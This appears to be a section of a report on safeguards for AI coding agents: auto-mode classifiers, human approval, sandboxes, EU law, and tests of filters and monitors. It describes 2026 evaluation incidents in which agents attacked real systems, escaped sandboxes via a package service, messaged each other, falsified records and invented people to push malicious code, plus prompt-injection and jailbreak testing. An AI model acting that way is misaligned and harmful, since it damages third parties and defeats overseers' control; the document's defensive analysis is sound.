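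### How auto mode replaces approvals

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require human approval. The two-stage classifier then checks any action the rules leave undecided, except file reads and most edits inside the project.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules on what to block. Anthropic sorts them into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. A short list of exceptions permits routine steps, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

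The classifier also has to determine what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic's current rules require specific consent. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a branch's history on the shared server) doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch. The permission normally covers only one action.

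Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier then blocks deployment. But the software sometimes shortens a long conversation to save space, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must always apply.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. An agent running unattended usually has no one to ask, so the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its task. Users can also require a prompt for particular commands, regardless of what the classifier would decide.

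Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls in Anthropic's first published test, but such an error usually requires only a retry. The 17% of dangerous actions that it missed matter more. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push. The miss rate was a lower 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data, where the danger depends less on what the user meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

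### Why an independent test found more misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts whose limits were easy to overstep. The prompts asked an agent to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each simulated system contained items the user was entitled to change and similar ones the agent had to leave alone. For instance, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered one of several jobs with nearly identical names. The researchers fixed the correct targets in advance, and a Claude model judged each action against them. A person who checked 50 of the model's verdicts agreed with 44.

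The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. The table sets the results beside Anthropic's.

| Test | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from real sessions | about 9 of 52 (17%) | about 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

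Part of the difference arises because the classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions in the independent test. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them in version-control software. This safeguard is weaker when a project file controls a running system. But the classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check.

The choice of actions matters more. Anthropic took its 52 examples from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose targets that are hard to tell apart. The right answer often depended on who owned a job or branch, and that information usually appears in tool outputs, which the classifier does not receive.

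The classifier also missed harmful actions more often when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered a broad range (77.6%), although the mix of tasks explains some of that gap. The classifier may react to the size of an operation and have little ability to check ownership.

Ji and colleagues emphasise that their figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They tested one model in simulated systems in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The 17% is the better guide to conspicuous overreach in ordinary programming, while the 81% is a reason for caution in organisations whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems where many items have similar names.

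Stricter blocking did not solve the problem. When a request concerned a high-impact system, auto mode blocked 34.8% of harmless actions, up from 9.2%, but still missed 74.7% of harmful ones. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation of high-risk actions instead of refusing them. This is a promising use of human approval because users know which job is theirs. If the prompt listed each job's owner, users could identify their own job in seconds, which the classifier lacks the information to do. The researchers did not test how often people would answer correctly.

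### Automation bias and dismissed warnings

Approval fatigue sets in after many requests, but people can also misjudge the first one because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

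| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures can't predict errors in a hospital. But the set-up resembles work with a coding agent, because a long run of sensible commands builds trust as the first ten mammograms did.

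The design of an approval prompt can worsen reviewers' bias towards approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Reviewers are therefore likely to approve an action if accepting it takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation.

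*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from an AI don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to output that is harder to check. An approval prompt should therefore show evidence of what a command will change and leave out the agent's argument for running it.

People who review flags can make the opposite mistake and reject a correct warning. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise. Some environments were broken, and others rewarded models for cheating. A person had to review each flag, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they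 should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A long run of false alarms can teach reviewers to dismiss flags out of habit. If one flag in 20 is real, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 95% of the time and may never hear about the real ones they missed. A developer can find out how often reviewers dismiss real problems by mixing known bad cases into the queue and having a second person recheck a sample of the dismissals.

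### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). A general coding assistant would usually fall outside the category.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the companies that supply these systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use.

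Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest to this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* states that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

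Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a duty to make people aware of automation bias will be enough. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias also depends on how motivated people are and how work is organised at the deployer, the body that uses the system. Deployers have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary skills. A regulator would also struggle to prove that bias had affected a decision, because often nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Their concern is justified, since a company could train its staff on automation bias and still give them more decisions than they can review.

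### Choosing which actions should wait

Each approval request costs a person's time, and it is worth that cost only if the person might prevent a sufficiently large loss. A rough estimate of its value is

value of asking = p × c × L

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the person notices, and L is the loss that a refusal would prevent. Suppose a change to a live database has a 1% chance of causing $20,000 of damage. If the person catches half of such mistakes, asking is worth $100. If the person catches only 13.6%, as in the tester study, it is worth about $27. Both exceed the $3 cost of two minutes' work by an engineer paid $90 an hour. For a routine command with a one-in-10,000 chance of doing $500 of damage, asking is worth at most five cents, and ten seconds of the engineer's time costs 25.

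Each approval request leaves the person with less attention for later ones. The formula omits this effect, so a developer should set the threshold for requesting approval higher than the formula gives. The following procedure also accounts for what the person can know.

1. List the actions the agent can take, and let it carry out those that someone can reverse cheaply. People can review the results afterwards.
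2. Remove access to anything the agent never needs. A prompt gives poor protection here, because somebody may approve it by mistake.
3. For the remaining actions, work out who has the information to judge them. A classifier can block a command that would publish a password. A person should decide when the answer depends on what the user meant or who owns the data.
4. Estimate the value of asking, and reserve approval for large losses that are hard to reverse. Likely candidates are payments, deletions of shared data and changes to live systems.
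5. Build the request around the consequences. It should state what will change, how many items the change affects, who owns them and whether anyone can undo it. Refusing should take no more effort than approving.
6. Assign the decision to someone who understands it and may refuse without penalty. If that person doesn't answer in time, the action should not run.
7. Count the requests each person receives. If there are too many to read, combine related steps into a plan or restrict the agent's access, but keep a separate approval for each irreversible step.
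8. Insert harmless test requests that a careful person would refuse, and measure how many people refuse them. If most people approve them, the developer needs another safeguard.

Manheim and Homewood recommend recording, for each method of supervision, the risks it addresses, the conditions it depends on, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. That record should be updated as the system changes, because an approval process that worked when a person supervised one agent may fail when the same person has to supervise ten.

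Under this procedure, the agent that the programmer asked to clean up old branches could list them and delete any local copies that also exist on the server without approval. Before deleting anything from the shared server, the agent would send the programmer one request listing each branch's name, owner and last change. The programmer could then cross out any that somebody still needs.

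## Combining safeguards and limiting access

Filters, monitors and people all miss some harm, so developers combine several safeguards and hope each will catch what the others miss. How much a second safeguard adds depends on how well it handles the cases the first one missed.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful actions and a reviewer misses 20%. Multiplying the two gives 2%. That is the share that gets past both if their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is as likely to catch an action the filter missed as any other. The general formula is

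share that both miss = m × r

where m is the first safeguard's miss rate and r is the share of its misses that the second safeguard also misses. A developer can use the second safeguard's overall miss rate for r only if the two are about equal.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers makes it possible to check, because the classifier judged the same dangerous commands that the testers saw.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
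|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands (11.0%), and the testers missed 86.4%. The testers caught only 6 of the classifier's misses, so 110 commands (10.4%) got past both. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those misses, and about 100 commands (9.5%) would have got past both. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming that each tester's case was independent of the rest.

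The gap between 9.5% and 10.4% is small only because the testers caught so little. It can be much larger with two good safeguards. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both.

Anthropic's account doesn't describe the 110 commands, but the overlap likely arose because the testers and the classifier both relied heavily on the text of the command, and some dangerous commands look routine. Another check based on the same text will tend to miss the same commands. A second safeguard adds more if it uses different evidence, such as a record of what the command did in a sandbox, or if it restricts what the agent can reach regardless of the command.

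Safeguards can also fail together because they share a switch, as when one setting turned off both Anthropic's biology filters for contractors and the logging that reviewers needed. Suppose two filters with independent errors each miss 10% of harmful requests, but a configuration mistake disables both for 2% of traffic. The share that gets through is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 3.0%

A mistake affecting one request in 50 has tripled the harm that gets past the filters.

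Extra layers also have drawbacks. If any one can block a request, their false positives add up, so two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests may together block nearly 2%. When existing protection is strong, another layer may add too little benefit to measure. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt-injection attacks on Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was 0.09%, which would produce an average of less than one success in 720 attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence that auto mode helped.

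### Limits on what an agent can reach

Software can enforce an access limit without judging whether an action is harmful. The sandbox in Claude Code, for example, uses controls built into the operating system. The agent can read files and change those inside the project folder, but it has no network access by default. A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent's code a separate operating system. Code that takes complete control of that system still has to get through another barrier to reach the real computer.

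Network controls check each outgoing connection and allow only approved destinations. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic points out that they then can't be stolen from inside it, whether because of a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. A developer can also limit what an agent's tools can do. For example, a company can safely give an agent wider use of a database if the agent can only read the records.

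Persuasive wording has no effect on access limits, so they are unlikely to fail in the same cases as a classifier. But they can fail completely. A filter that misses 10% of attempts still stops most of them, while a network connection left open by mistake stays open in every run until somebody notices. Testing can reveal a gap, but only formal verification can show that none exists, and only for the cases its proof covers.

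### Three products, three boundaries

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it limits access in three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the boundary protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | A temporary container, or isolated environment, on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's systems and other customers; the user's computer is not involved | The agent has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's own files |
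| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | Files outside the project, against changes, and the network | Users must understand commands well enough to approve exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Everything outside the folders the user has shared, including stored credentials | The computer has to start a whole virtual machine, and security software cannot see inside it |

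None of these boundaries protects the material the agent is working on. Claude Code can still ruin the project, and Cowork can damage a shared folder. Cowork reduces that risk by letting the user share a folder as read-only, or let the agent read and write files but not delete them.

Claude Code's sandbox also has a weakness that the first version of Cowork avoided. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so a tired user or a persuasive instruction can cause a command to run outside it. Cowork originally kept the entire agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond to the user. Anthropic therefore moved the part that handles the conversation out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security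 minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and networks the code can reach.

Across all three products, the widely used isolation software held up, while the parts Anthropic wrote itself were more likely to fail. Other developers have spent years attacking and repairing the standard components, but a company's own additions may not have been tested this way.

### When data left anyway

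In the February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee thought a colleague needed help. Anthropic notes that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. Asking for approval would probably have helped little, because the request would have gone to the same deceived employee. Only access limits would have helped, either by blocking the network destination or by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

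Network limits failed in a separate case that an outsider reported to Anthropic. Hidden instructions in a user's file caused Cowork to send other files to someone else's Anthropic account. The network controls allowed the transfer because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work. The sandbox worked as designed, but it checked only where data was going, not whose account would receive it.

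A narrower network rule could have prevented this, and Anthropic has since added one. It allows a request to Anthropic's service only if the request belongs to the user's own session. Anthropic has concluded that approving a destination gives the agent access to every function available there. For example, a company that approves a file-sharing site so that its agent can download documents may also be allowing the agent to publish them.

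Anthropic says that safeguards in the model had nothing unusual to detect in either case. This is convincing for the exercise, where the user really had given the instructions, but less so for the file, since Claude Code now screens file contents for hidden instructions. Such screening might have caught the attack, but not with the certainty of a rule that refuses the transfer.

Approvals can also come too late to protect anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's code run before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed them by delaying the code until the user had answered.

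### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In a cybersecurity evaluation, testers often ask a model to break into a simulated system. They usually turn off the filters that customers' models have, to measure what the model can do without them. This removes several safeguards at once, so containment depends mostly on the access limits.

In 2026, models acted against real systems during evaluations by Anthropic's testing partner, by OpenAI, and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Internet access was left open by mistake in one case, blocked in a way that could be bypassed in another, and allowed on purpose in the last.

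| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers assumed | The partner's test environment had no internet access | The sandbox could not reach the internet through its software-installation service | The risk from open internet access was acceptable |
| What failed | A misconfiguration had left the internet open | Agents exploited unknown flaws in that service | No control kept the agents' online actions within the exercise |
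| How long it took to discover | About seven months for the earliest incident, from January to August | Nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face; eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access, which one team saw at the time | About three days, from 25 to 28 July |

#### A network left open

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, when in fact it did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An internal research model broke into another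 company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

None of these models had to escape from anything. Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found the first three the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to keep sandboxes offline by default and to confirm this before each evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for routes outside the exercise. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no access, which may be false. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and began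 using the classifier that ends a run when a model tries to escape.

#### A flaw in a sealed sandbox

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the network controls did block direct connections. But agents sometimes need to install software, so they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied approved packages. Artifactory had its own internet connection, so confirming that the sandbox was offline would not have been enough. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to relay their requests to the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

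OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw some of the messages and the unauthorised internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the service, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They closed the known routes and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

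The repair removed particular weaknesses but kept the design that had made them dangerous, in which untrusted agents shared a complicated, internet-connected service. The agents then broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) emphasises that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines and applies separate network controls to the sandbox and to the group of computers around it, so that a single failure should not let an agent escape. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company also requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning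 run on hold.

OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false.

#### Access granted on purpose

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and face conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

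In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer recognised the problem and refused. Human approval worked better here than in the tester study, perhaps because maintainers know their own project and have a reason to protect it. AISI still considers several cases close calls, because stopping the agent depended on someone's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

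The agents never broke out of AISI's sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute is now building narrower network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Testers also have to justify internet access for each evaluation.

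### Which other safeguards would have helped

Anthropic replayed its incidents against its other safeguards and found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. Its new real-time monitors also caught the behaviour reliably, although the company built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

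The offline monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because they treated the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated as true. Pairing such a monitor with a classifier that evaluates the action protects better than adding another monitor that reads the same reasoning.

OpenAI reports that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so this result may overstate the chance of catching a new kind of incident. Other protections would also have helped. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

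These results support removing as few safeguards as possible during a test. A developer measuring a model's skill at cyberattacks may need to turn off the filter that blocks them, but can still keep a separate check that stops actions against systems outside the exercise.

### What the reviews found

Anthropic's view of its models changed as it investigated. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued its attack in most reruns.

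Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the OpenAI incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including some that recognised it went beyond their task.

How well safeguards combine depends partly on the number of agents. The shared message board made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others, although separate sandboxes should have limited each failure to what a single agent could discover. Any estimate that treated each sandbox as an independent barrier would have been badly wrong.

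Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and warn that these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. Their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's response. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The criticism is fair regarding the omission of OpenAI's response, because the decision to let the evaluation continue in June is among those that outsiders most need to examine.

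METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was also starting to get employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. AISI also plans a METR review. METR runs its own evaluations, and METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of them had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

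### Isolation against visibility

A strong boundary around an agent can prevent a company from seeing what the agent does. Businesses evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't inspect the agent's work. This software watches programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack, but it can't see inside the virtual machine that contains Cowork. Administrators can retrieve event logs, but only afterwards.

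Checks placed outside the boundary may also lack the information they need. Anthropic could not prevent the transfer to an outsider's account from its own servers, because a request from Cowork looked the same there as one from any other customer. It had to put the check inside the virtual machine, where the request's origin could be identified. Similarly, if hidden instructions cause an agent to send data through an approved service, the logs may show only a successful, authorised request.

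Putting the monitor inside the boundary creates a different risk, because the agent may be able to interfere with it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records the team evaluated, although every falsification the team saw was small. Reviewers who trusted those records would have been wrong about what the agents had done.

A developer can reduce the conflict by recording files and network connections as they cross the sandbox's boundary and keeping the records where the agent cannot alter them. This does not capture activity inside the sandbox. A monitor that covers it has to send its data out, and the developer has to make sure the agent cannot use the same route. OpenAI's agents used the service that installed their software as a route out.

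## Testing whether the safeguards work

OpenAI had tested the sandbox that its agents escaped from in 2026, but a test supports only the claim it was designed to check. The developer therefore starts by stating that claim. The developer then builds sets of harmful and harmless cases, measures the safeguard's errors on both, and lets skilled people attack the safeguard and adapt to what they learn. After fixing the problems they find, the developer retests the safeguard on cases its builders never saw, and keeps measuring after release.

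### Stating the claim

To test a safeguard, evaluators need a claim that specifies the attacker, the harm, the version of the system and the amount of effort the safeguard should withstand. "The filter blocks weapons requests" is too vague. Anthropic identifies universal jailbreaks as the main threat to its stricter weapons safeguards. A universal jailbreak gets detailed answers to most questions in a field, so a single leaked answer is not a failure by that standard.

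Sharma and colleagues defend the standard with a simple model in which a weapons project is a series of steps. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is

0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%

This version leaves out partial answers, which the researchers include in their model. Both assume that the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere. The researchers call their model illustrative.

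### Building the test sets

A harmful test case should be one that would do harm without the safeguard. When Sharma and colleagues collected jailbreak attempts for their 2025 filter, they discarded those that failed even against an unprotected model. Counting these as blocked would have overstated how well the filter worked. They also set aside 5,681 attempts of kinds the filter had not been trained on.

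The testers then need a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. Sharma and colleagues had an unprotected model answer each question and listed the key points in its answers. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer under test. In their first public test, an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. But most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading instead of defeating the filter, and the researchers think many of those answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

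A developer could also make the same filter look strong or weak by choosing different test questions. Only four reports contained a harmful answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. The researchers therefore recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

The harmless set should include ordinary traffic as well as requests that resemble harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 random conversations, along with everyday chemistry questions and technical exam questions. Even 5,000 conversations give only a rough estimate when errors are rare. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

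### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Suppose a filter stops 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks, a miss rate of 1%. Real attackers may succeed more often, because anyone who discovers one of the ten attacks that work can reuse it and pass it on. Attackers also learn from each block and change their next attempt, which a test with recorded attacks doesn't capture. The builders have often seen the recorded attacks or trained the filter on similar ones, which can lower the measured miss rate.

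Attackers succeed far more often when they can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection test made by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The single-attempt figure therefore understates the risk from a patient attacker by a factor of 50 or more.

These figures do not show how much the adapting helped. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once

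1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

of the time, which is more than the observed rate. The 0.1% is rounded, and some targets are probably much harder than others, so that repeated attempts on them achieve little. To measure adaptation separately, testers would have to compare 100 adaptive attempts with 100 that ignore earlier results.

### Letting skilled testers adapt

Anthropic's first large adaptive test of its weapons filter was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them actively took part. The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of how the safeguard worked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their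 answers had counted.

None of the 113 reports got at least half as much detail as the unprotected model gave on all ten questions. Nine reached that level on more than six questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

The researchers estimate from usage logs that testers spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They checked the estimate against the testers' self-reported hours, which may have inflated it. A larger limitation is that the testers attacked the impractical first version of the filter, so the results are weak evidence of how well a version that customers would tolerate would resist attack. Testers could also get paid for answers with half the full detail, so they had little reason to seek more harmful ones.

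Government testers got further, as Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI tested several versions of the filter before and after release. They found universal jailbreaks and built automated systems that improved a weak attack step by step until it was universal. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left related ones open.

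The government teams and the bounty hunters tested different versions, so greater skill and access may not fully explain why only the government teams succeeded. Still, the contrast is a reason to distrust a clean result from a single group of testers.

### Retesting on attacks the builders never saw

After fixing a safeguard, the developer will retest it on the attacks that prompted the fix. It may pass because it has learned to recognise only those examples. Better evidence comes from a held-out set, a group of cases that the developer cannot see or use while building the safeguard.

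Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of test, using failures inserted into real coding sessions, existing fixed benchmarks and dynamic attacks. According to Anthropic, the pilot lasted two weeks. Apollo sent Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects.

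Apollo then ran the new version of the classifier on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The withheld attacks are good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the examples Anthropic studied. The 12% and 7% figures are weaker evidence because they include attacks Anthropic had seen. The same team made both sets, so the withheld attacks may resemble the shared ones more closely than another team's would. The result also does not show how well the stronger version would perform if Apollo spent another two weeks adapting to it. Anthropic adds that the attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's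 account of the exercise gives no false-positive rate.

The definition of a miss also affects these rates. Apollo notes that developers must decide whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. A monitor designed to step in only at publication would fail a test that required earlier action, even if it prevented all the harm.

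A held-out set becomes a less reliable test as developers use it to make decisions. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, combined a probe with a separate classifier, chose the weights that performed best on their test set, and reported the result on that same set. Equal weights did almost as well, so choosing the weights this way probably gave them only a small advantage. With many more settings to adjust, a developer could fit a safeguard closely to the test set without training on it.

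### What a test with no failures can show

None of the prompt-injection attacks in the test that Trajectory Labs ran on auto mode succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

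(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 720 attempts the limit is about 0.4%, but the attempts came from 72 scenarios that the testers ran ten times each. An attack that fails once will probably fail again under the same conditions, so we learn much less from ten runs of one scenario than we would from ten different scenarios.

| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | Upper limit |
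|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | 720 | about 0.4% |
| Each scenario | 72 | about 4% |

The 4% limit applies to the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would work at least once in ten runs. It is the safer figure to quote because it does not assume that repeated runs are independent. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 different scenarios, and testing more models on the same scenarios would not help. The published percentages imply 720 attempts for each model, so the three Claude models together faced 2,160 attempts without a failure, but these covered the same 72 scenarios.

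Neither limit covers new kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the models it was testing. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports on a public competition in which attacks that had worked on weaker models "barely transferred upward" to stronger ones. Auto mode's clean result may therefore be partly due to outdated attacks. A few weeks after Anthropic published that result, Willison (2026) discussed an exploit against Claude Code in which the model never followed hidden instructions, so prompt-injection tests would not have measured the risk, however many were run.

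The same evaluation gives better evidence about OpenAI's Codex, because enough attacks succeeded to allow a comparison. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was switched on. The reviewer evidently helped, though OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test also excluded the protections both companies build into their browser extensions.

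### Counting successes, vulnerabilities and costs

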